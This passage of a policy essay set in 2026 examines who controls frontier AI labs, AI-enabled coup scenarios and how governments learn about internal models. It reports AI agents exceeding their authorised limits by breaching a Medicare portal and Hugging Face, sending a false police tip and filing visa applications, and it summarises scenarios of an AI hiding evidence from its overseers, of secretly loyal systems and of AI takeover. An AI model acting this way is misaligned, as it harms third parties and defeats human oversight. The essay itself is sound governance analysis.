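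OpenAI could have kept this promise and still devoted very little of its compute to safety. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is roughly 21,000, which would have been just over 1% of its fleet two years later. (The share would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received.) A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share as a company's fleet grows, so anyone negotiating such a pledge should ask for a share of the compute the company has at any given time, and for some way to check it.

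### Customers, investors and cloud contracts

A sceptic could object that companies are not free to move their chips around like this, because they have bills to pay, shareholders to satisfy and customers who will leave if the product gets worse.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that by the end of September Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion either couldn't be cancelled or was due whether or not the company used the chips. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. These contracts influence Anthropic by increasing its need for revenue.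 The terms that Tom's Hardware lists set what Anthropic must pay, and none of them reserves chips for customers.

Investors have less power than usual. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. The prospectus also informs investors of Anthropic's plans. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Shareholders who accept that plan might even want more compute to go to research.

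Customers are the main constraint on how a laboratory can reallocate its compute. If Anthropic had moved 20 percentage points of its compute away from customers in the first half of 2026, it would have taken about three-quarters of the compute that earned its $16.3 billion of revenue. If revenue had fallen in proportion, the company would have lost about $12 billion of it in six months. Some of that loss might have been permanent. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic's big customers were already pushing their staff towards alternatives. Almost half of the revenue also came through the clouds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which rent Anthropic much of its compute and would not have wanted less to sell.

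Still, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could have survived six months of this. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, so it couldn't have kept going for many years. A company that expected a few months of faster research to put it permanently ahead might think this worth the money.

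It could also take the chips from another use. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for Claude was growing. Such a delay frees compute, and customers cannot know how it is used.

The objection therefore holds for a sudden cut that lasts for years, but it is much weaker for a gradual shift in a growing company, which only has to decide where its new chips go. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute rose by $6.6 billion. Roughly 70% of the increase went to training, research and internal use, and the company's revenue still grew fourteenfold.

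## The few people who decide inside a laboratory

By Greg Brockman's account, two executives decided in 2025 how much of OpenAI's compute went to research. Forecasters worry about bigger decisions in equally few hands, such as whether to keep using a system that might be dangerous. Their warnings often combine three separate claims:

- Few people know what a laboratory's best system can do.
- Few people decide what happens to it.
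- Those few could use it for their own ends.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a thousand employees may use a model that only the chief executive can release, and the chief executive may still be unable to give it secret orders because engineers would see them in the logs.

Each claim also needs different evidence. Access lists would show who knows about a system, and charters, votes and minutes would show who decides. To check the third claim, an outsider would have to learn whose orders the system obeys, who else can read those orders and what the system refuses to do.

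### Ten votes on Agent-4

Kokotajlo and colleagues give the biggest decision in their story to a committee. In October 2027, after the safety team's memo leaks, the White House amends its contract with OpenBrain so that several government employees join the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee. Officials also consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but drop the idea when OpenBrain's employees protest.

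Before the committee votes on Agent-4, the worried researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system they can't trust. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company carry on at almost full speed.

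In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. The two votes that change determine whether humanity survives. The narrow margin is a storytelling device, since the authors finished the first ending and then added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. But *AI 2027* seriously predicts, as one of the takeaways in its summary, that a small group of company leaders and officials will make the pivotal decisions with little oversight.

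After the vote to continue, the committee keeps its authority but no longer knows the relevant facts. Agent-5, the next system, works out what sort of evidence would make the members stop and ensures that they never see any.

After the vote to slow down, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Those companies' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. The committee grows to five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's written goals and rules, and its formal orders override those of individual leaders. Every member can also read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot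 against the others.

These rules protect the committee members from one another but give everyone else much less protection. The summary of *AI 2027* calls this ending "OpenBrain Committee Takeover". In it, the superintelligence serves the committee's goals, and the committee happens to use its power in ways that are largely good for the world.

In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this arrangement can't last. They think the members could plausibly hand control to Congress and eventually to the public, or purge their opponents and end democracy for good. The better outcome depends a good deal on the members disagreeing with each other. When the members argue, for example, about AI help in the 2028 election, they give both parties equal access, partly because an unhappy member could go to the press.

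### Coups that need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) why such a small group might be able to overpower everyone else. In the past, anyone trying to seize power needed soldiers to obey them, officials to run the country and workers to keep working, and the attempt sometimes failed because enough of these people refused. If AI systems can do these jobs, a leader needs far fewer people to cooperate.

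The three authors describe several ways this could happen. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems openly loyal to them. Insiders could give a system a secret loyalty, which it then passes on to the systems it helps to build. Or a few people could keep the best systems for strategy, weapons or hacking to themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that if an AI's rules require it to obey the chief executive, he could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. They think this would probably not be illegal.

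In RAND's The AGI Coup, by contrast, the AI systems stop obeying people and seize power for themselves. A coup by executives relies on systems that are too obedient. Better control of AI would help prevent the coup RAND describes, but it could make a coup by executives easier. A government worried about executives would want rules on whose orders count, a requirement that several people approve important changes, and logs that many people can read.

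The two dangers overlap. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself.

The argument is weakest where it depends on military force. The military coup that Kokotajlo and colleagues find easiest to imagine requires large forces of AI-controlled drones and robots, which no laboratory has. But AI systems are already taking over some of the work inside companies. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training, a job in which a person could object to an order or call a journalist.

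An AI system might object too. Under Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The rule is useful, but Anthropic wrote it and can change it. Companies also make helpful-only versions of their models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, so outsiders would need to know which version the executives use and who can see their requests.

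### Decisions that laboratories have already made

None of the decisions that follow was anything like a coup, so they test only the first two claims.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, the company's largest investor and main supplier of compute, found out minutes before the public did. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. OpenAI agreed to take Altman back less than five days after the board dismissed him.

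Only a few people made that decision or knew about it in advance, and it failed because it needed the cooperation of hundreds of others. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to weaken this check. In 2023, OpenAI could have done very little with its models and chips without its staff. A laboratory whose AI systems did most of the research could lose 700 people and keep going, so control of those systems would matter more than it did then, and a threat by staff to leave would carry less weight.

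In September 2024 OpenAI described a board safety committee with the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* lists four members and finds it unclear how independent they are, since they also sit on the full board. The authority OpenAI described concerns launches, so it would not cover the vote in *AI 2027*, which is about a model that stays inside the company.

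Changing a policy may matter more than a decision about one model. In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. That process involves more people than a chief executive acting alone, and the trust's members have no financial stake. But no government had a vote, although a rule about when to stop developing dangerous AI affects many people outside the company.

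The new policy took effect on 24 February, the same day that Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The dates don't show that one caused the other. But outsiders judging the change that week knew only the released models, which were months behind the one Anthropic's staff were now using.

OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 went in the opposite direction. Altman said in July that the breach of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August the company announced that it was pausing some model work because Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman's explanation that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety.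 Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough and that it didn't need to slow down. Two small groups of executives, both preparing to sell shares to the public, had reached opposite conclusions. (Anthropic's gap with OpenAI later narrowed, as a post of 31 August described a pause in some of its riskier training.)

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI itself defined "Critical", judged that Astra met the definition and that the new protections were sufficient, and then released the model. Its judgments may have been correct. The same week, Brockman ended a briefing for reporters with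 the words "Welcome to the AGI era", whereas in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise a company brings its claim of AGI to the government.

OpenAI paused again in late September. The Associated Press reported that it had stopped training its latest models. According to the company's statement, the pause also covered testing its most capable models and running them with tools. Days later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The pause is the closest real parallel to the vote on Agent-4, because it limited what the company did with its models internally. OpenAI chose to slow down, which undermines the idea that competition makes such a choice impossible. The public accounts mostly attribute these decisions to "OpenAI", so it is unclear how many people made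 them and whether anyone argued for carrying on.

Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development. That counts as consulting outsiders, but hearing a company's concerns doesn't necessarily give officials a say in how it responds.

### Staff, investors and rivals

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, is the clearest sign of what laboratory staff think. Its signatories warn that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

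akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserves a copy of the list from the first day. It has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,224 when thezvi wrote about the letter a day later.

Unlike the 2023 revolt, this letter put pressure on Washington rather than on the laboratories' own leadership. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Still, 267 of the first day's signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

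The letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Its signatories want the option of a pause, not a pause itself, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But the letter makes it easier for them to demand a pause later, because employees at each company now know that hundreds of people at rival companies share their concern. Google and OpenAI staff took the same approach earlier in 2026 in a letter opposing government pressure on AI companies to drop their limits on military use. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that such pressure works only if "none of us know where the others stand".

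Investors and cloud suppliers have more power over a company's money than over its daily choices, and they don't always want caution. Companies tied to AI make up about 40% of the American stock market, according to Axios, so a long slowdown would hurt many shareholders. A cloud company could refuse to run a laboratory's models, but it earns money by renting out the chips. Microsoft had its greatest influence over OpenAI in 2023 because it could offer the staff jobs, and it used that influence to help undo the board's decision.

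Rival laboratories also limit an executive's power, mostly by making it harder to stop. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. OpenAI's pauses show that this isn't strictly true, since a company can stop alone for a couple of weeks and still release a leading model. But as research speeds up, a company loses more progress in a pause of the same length. With a 25-fold speed-up, it would lose 50 weeks of progress at the human pace by pausing for two weeks.

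A coup would also be harder if rivals had similar models, because the plotters would have no monopoly on the best AI. A slowdown that applied to everyone would keep this protection, but if one company slowed alone, a less careful rival might gain a monopoly. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories themselves to work together on pacing, saying this was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

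### The power of the state

The US government can overrule a laboratory quickly. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched only days before, after the government ordered it to suspend access for everyone who wasn't a US national. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and that the company couldn't easily restrict use by nationality. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Nolan reports that officials later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

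An order that bars a company's own employees from a model restricts internal deployment, which is strong evidence against the idea that only the executives' choices matter. However, the government acted against models that the company had already launched. Officials would have to know that a model exists before they could use the same power on one that only staff have seen.

The order was also the decision of a few people. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government hadn't published the order, so customers had to rely on Anthropic's description. Giving the state a larger role can move a decision from one small group to another without letting many more people see how the new group reaches it.

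### The odds of a government project

The best available estimate of who will be in charge comes from a three-hour forecasting workshop, reported in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Eleven of the 26 people invited took part: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. A RAND facilitator led the discussion.

The participants considered AIR-10, short for "10x AI R&D multiplier", a system that makes the research of leading teams go ten times as fast. In principle, judges could test this by comparing one week of work by teams using the system with ten weeks of work by teams using no AI from after 2022. The definition covers work on algorithms and new model designs, but not hardware design or the engineering of large training runs.

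The organisers then asked participants to assume that somebody in the United States develops the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and to estimate the probability that a government-led project builds and acquires it. A project counts only if the government decides when development starts and stops, acquires the finished model, and chooses how to use it. The average of the participants' median estimates was 34%, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%.

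| Who builds the first AIR-10 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A government-led consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor working for the government | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A company that the government nationalises partway through | 4% |
| A company that the government legally compels | 3% |
| No government-led project | 66% |

The 66% in the last row covers every outcome that falls short of a strict definition of a government-led project. It includes a future in which the President receives a daily report on a training run and can order the company to stop, but never does, and the company then keeps the model. It also includes a future in which a law makes the company hand over a copy after training, if the government had no control over the training itself. Some of the futures in the 66% involve heavy regulation, while in others the government hardly notices,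 so the figure is not the chance that a few executives decide alone.

A government-led project would not displace company staff either. In the contractor and compulsion cases, a private laboratory does all the work, and a consortium would probably include several private laboratories. These three cases make up 26 of the 34 percentage points. A government laboratory does all the work in only 4 of them.

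*AI 2027* would probably belong in the 66% by the workshop's definition. Its AI systems pass the tenfold mark between March and August 2027, but the government doesn't join the Oversight Committee until October. The government is heavily involved in the story, but only after OpenBrain has built the system that this forecast is about. Workshop participants doubted a government project partly because AI might develop too fast, and AIR-10 might have too few attention-grabbing features, for officials to act in time.

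The estimate depends on the judgement of 11 people, and the discussion barely changed their minds. Among the 35 past American innovations that the organisers also showed them, the government led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the AI developments. A statistical tool that weighted each type of innovation equally put the chance for AIR-10 at 59%, well above the participants' 34%. The organisers also cite a Metaculus forecast that gave a 13% chance of a government project developing "transformative AI", which is a different threshold. Planners should take both possibilities seriously, as the organisers recommend.

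If the government did lead, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project. Courts and Congress have more ways to check a federal agency than a private company, but secrecy would weaken those checks. Davidson and his co-authors worry about heads of state as well as executives, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how a President could claim authority over military AI as commander-in-chief. A government project makes it harder for a chief executive to use the system for his own ends, but easier for a President.

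## How and when governments find out

Officials can't respond to a model that only a laboratory's staff have seen until they find out about it. Three delays come between an event in a laboratory and a government's response:

- Discovery, from the event until the company realises it has happened.
- Disclosure, from then until somebody tells a government.
- Decision, from then until an official with authority acts.

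Strictly speaking, detection lag covers only the first two. The third belongs with them because a message can sit in a government inbox for days before someone who can act on it reads it.

Each delay needs its own remedy. A company that monitors its AI agents more closely will discover incidents sooner, but it may still not report them. A reporting deadline speeds up disclosure, but the period usually begins only when the company discovers the incident. To decide faster, the government needs experts who understand the report and a known place for companies to send it.

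### The Medicare breach

Dates are available for all three delays in one case from 2026. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

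| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the problem, tells the signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
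| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces the breach and a taskforce | 97 |

It was still 18 June in San Francisco when the breach happened, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* uses that date, which makes the delay before the email 84 days. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, which doesn't fit the released documents.)

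OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, about two-thirds of the time that passed before it told anyone. Discovery might have taken much longer, because OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs that it began only after its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed it.

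Disclosure took at least another 29 days. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then emailed a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for about a day and a half.

The government took five days to close the portal and 14 to set up a taskforce. Officials had rated the incident as low impact, which was reasonable, since the agent had seen aggregate statistics and file names but, as far as anyone could tell, no patient records. However, KBIA reports that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days after Australia was told about the breach.

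### Other incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face case moved much faster. OpenAI's agents attacked the company, which hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

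Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest problem at least three months after it happened. In October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. One model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department when it should have filled in a practice form, and another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

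| Case | Event | Company knew | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the agency |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, to the public |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, to the public |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October, to the police |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | By October | October, to the public |

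In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, most of the delay came before the company knew what its own agent had done. A stricter deadline for telling governments would have shortened the delay only slightly. In September, OpenAI promised to report incidents publicly within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If the longer deadline had run from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 28 August, still 70 days after the breach.

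These cases probably make discovery look quicker than it usually is, because the table includes only incidents that companies eventually found.

### Why a breakthrough is harder to report

An incident often leaves traces outside the company, such as a victim's server logs or a police tip that leads nowhere, but a model that becomes much better at AI research may leave none. The staff may notice the improvement within days because they use the model for their work, so discovery should usually be faster than it was for Medicare. But they can be wrong, as some of Anthropic's staff were about Mythos Preview in its first weeks.

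A company might well take longer to disclose a breakthrough than a breach. A breakthrough doesn't bring the need to warn anyone or the risk of prosecution that a breach can, and competitors would like to know how it was done. Companies like to announce good results, and OpenAI has publicised the mathematics its unreleased models have produced, but they have less reason to announce how much a model is speeding up their own research.

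A rule that gives a company 15 days to report a breakthrough needs a date to count from, and CNAS allows that AGI may emerge without one. Even a modest delay can matter. If capability by METR's measure kept doubling every four months, as it has recently, a laboratory's best model would become about 1.6 times as capable in the 83 days before OpenAI emailed Australia.

### Rules written around release

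OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after their public release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release under voluntary arrangements. These agreements give government experts direct experience of a model, which is more useful than a company's description, but when they get access depends on when the model is released.

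*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June, tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

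Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 42 days before its first outside partners did. If the government had received access the full 30 days before those partners, it would have had the model 12 days after the staff. With GPT-4, it would have had access about five months after the staff. The order also covers models under development, so a developer may approach the government earlier, but is not required to.

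California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further on internal use than the federal order. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

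So California receives reports about models that the public can't see. But these are summaries of risk assessments, and a company might conclude that the risk is low without telling the state how much faster its research has become. The reports also come three months apart, which is a long time if research is accelerating. The law counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified.

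New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours. This speeds up disclosure, but a company that takes two months to discover an incident can still comply.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 training operations, or once the developer knows that it will. That could give Brussels early notice of a large model. But under one of the Act's recitals, which guide how courts read it, the duties for such models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exempts an AI system that only does research. The code of practice that accompanies the Act asks signatories for a detailed safety report on each model, due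 by the model's release. It also asks them to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

### Washington's measures since September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers more of what happens inside the laboratory than the June order does. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Better controls could shorten the time to discovery. But the internal team and the auditor report to the company's board committee, not to the government, so the accord does little for disclosure to the government. It is also voluntary, and the government doesn't appoint the auditor.

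Anthropic had promised earlier that month to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a model months before release and ask staff how they use it. That would help a government only if the evaluator was free to tell officials what they learned, so the confidentiality terms in the contract matter as much as access.

The more important change came in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, the NSA and two other federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

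Hoefer explains that this guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on it, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near-misses and asks companies to preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. A company that followed it would tell Washington about an internal model that had evaded its controls, which none of the release-based rules requires. The guidance wouldn't prompt a report about a model that sped up research tenfold while behaving as intended.

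Companies have a reason not to be fully candid. Hoefer points out that a good report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know.

Several bills in Congress would require incident reporting, but some would not cover the cases that inspired them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes one that Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a shutdown. But it would cover only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve a system that the company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model, so it seems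 to meet neither condition.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require the NSA to review covered models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would also have to share information about training and safety tests. The bill's effect on internal models would depend on whether "deployment" includes use by the company's own staff. In *AI 2027*, the same loophole keeps the British government uninformed.

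The FRONTIER Act would require audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also stop states from adding new incident-reporting duties, which could affect measures such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In November, one of its sponsors proposed keeping any state law that is more protective. A House bill from June comes closer to covering breakthroughs because it would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

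Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and take control in January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain under divided government. Committees can investigate AI companies without a new law, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have promised to do so. Committees can subpoena internal records, though someone has to know roughly what to ask for.

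| Channel | Status | What starts it | What a government learns about a model used only by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements and the June order | Voluntary | Usually a planned release | Whatever the company offers |
| SB 53 | In force | A regular schedule, or discovery of an incident | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A safety incident | That the incident happened |
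| EU AI Act and code | In force; the code is voluntary | Training compute, release or a serious incident | Perhaps that the model exists |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Continuous monitoring | Nothing directly |
| October guidance | Voluntary | A control incident or near-miss | What the model did and why |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | An incident outside testing | Nothing |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Release or deployment | Depends on the meaning of "deployment" |

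The June order sets its threshold by cyber capability, and the accord and the American AI Security Act add biological or chemical threats. These dangers are sensible to look for, but a model could excel at AI research, the capability forecasters expect to change everything else, without standing out in any of these areas.

### Whistleblowers and spies

Governments can also learn from whistleblowers, without the company's consent. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Whistleblowers can reveal things that a company has deliberately left out of its reports, but they risk their careers, so they tend to come forward only when they are alarmed. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes whistleblowing harder by sidelining or firing staff who sympathise with AI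 safety, for fear that they might talk.

Intelligence agencies can collect information continuously, but they are better placed to spy on foreign laboratories than on their own country's. American law puts much tighter limits on surveillance of Americans than of foreigners. In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House doesn't wiretap OpenBrain's employees until August 2027, and it does so to catch spies, not to learn what the company has built.

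An adversary with good spies can find out about a new model sooner than an ally with a signed agreement. In AI 2027, Chinese spies are already inside OpenBrain when Agent-2 appears in January 2027, while Britain and other close allies first get useful information in August.

### What the White House knows in *AI 2027*

The American government is kept informed for most of the story. The 50 officials who know about Agent-2 in January include 15 from the White House and 10 from the Department of Defense. In February, OpenBrain presents the model to the National Security Council, partly because only the executive branch could stop the company and partly because officials might find out anyway and be annoyed. Later that month, the company reports the theft of Agent-2. By May the President has seen an early version of Agent-3, which appeared in March.

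Officials take much longer to understand AI progress than to hear about it. They are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability, and they find it easy to think of AI as a good personal assistant while it only doubles or triples the speed of research. The White House doesn't grasp that an intelligence explosion is under way until August, when American systems are multiplying research speed by 25. A rule requiring faster reporting wouldn't have helped much, because the President had already been briefed.

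OpenBrain is also less open about bad news. In August it assures the President that its systems are fully obedient. The story never shows the company taking September's evidence against Agent-4 to the White House, and the safety team's memo leaks only in October. Research is running 50 times as fast as normal, so a month's delay means the government misses more than four years of progress at the human pace.

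In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, the company also volunteers its breakthrough, because it wants government support. Both accounts therefore suggest that a laboratory may be keen to tell the President how powerful its system is. *AI 2027* adds that the same laboratory may keep quiet about its doubts. Officials could then receive frequent, accurate briefings about the system's power without learning of those doubts, which are what they most need to know.

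### What national-security experts have asked for

The tracking of inputs and performance thresholds that CNAS recommends would reveal progress inside a laboratory only if officials could test its internal models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (January 2026) reports on a September 2025 meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol. They came from government, national-security institutions, universities and industry, and included RAND experts. They thought academic benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. The Federation therefore suggests signposts based on what systems can do, such as automating research and development or working alone for long periods.

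The Federation also suggests trusted arrangements for sharing information with developers, which would help governments learn of developments sooner. A coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, would bring intelligence and planning together to help officials decide faster. The Federation also wants wargames that include a loss of control over AI. Participants complained that government efforts were fragmented and mostly aimed at today's systems.

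Some of this now exists. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027. The federal government has also begun to build an incident channel. There is still no signpost for automated research. Lieu attended the Capitol meeting, but his bill ten months later left out systems that a company does not release.

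In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose work includes studying the path towards AGI and preparing the department's policy on it. This could shorten the third delay, since a department that has thought about AGI beforehand should recognise it sooner. The committee will still need information from the laboratories to know how close they are to AGI.

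### Do governments already know enough?

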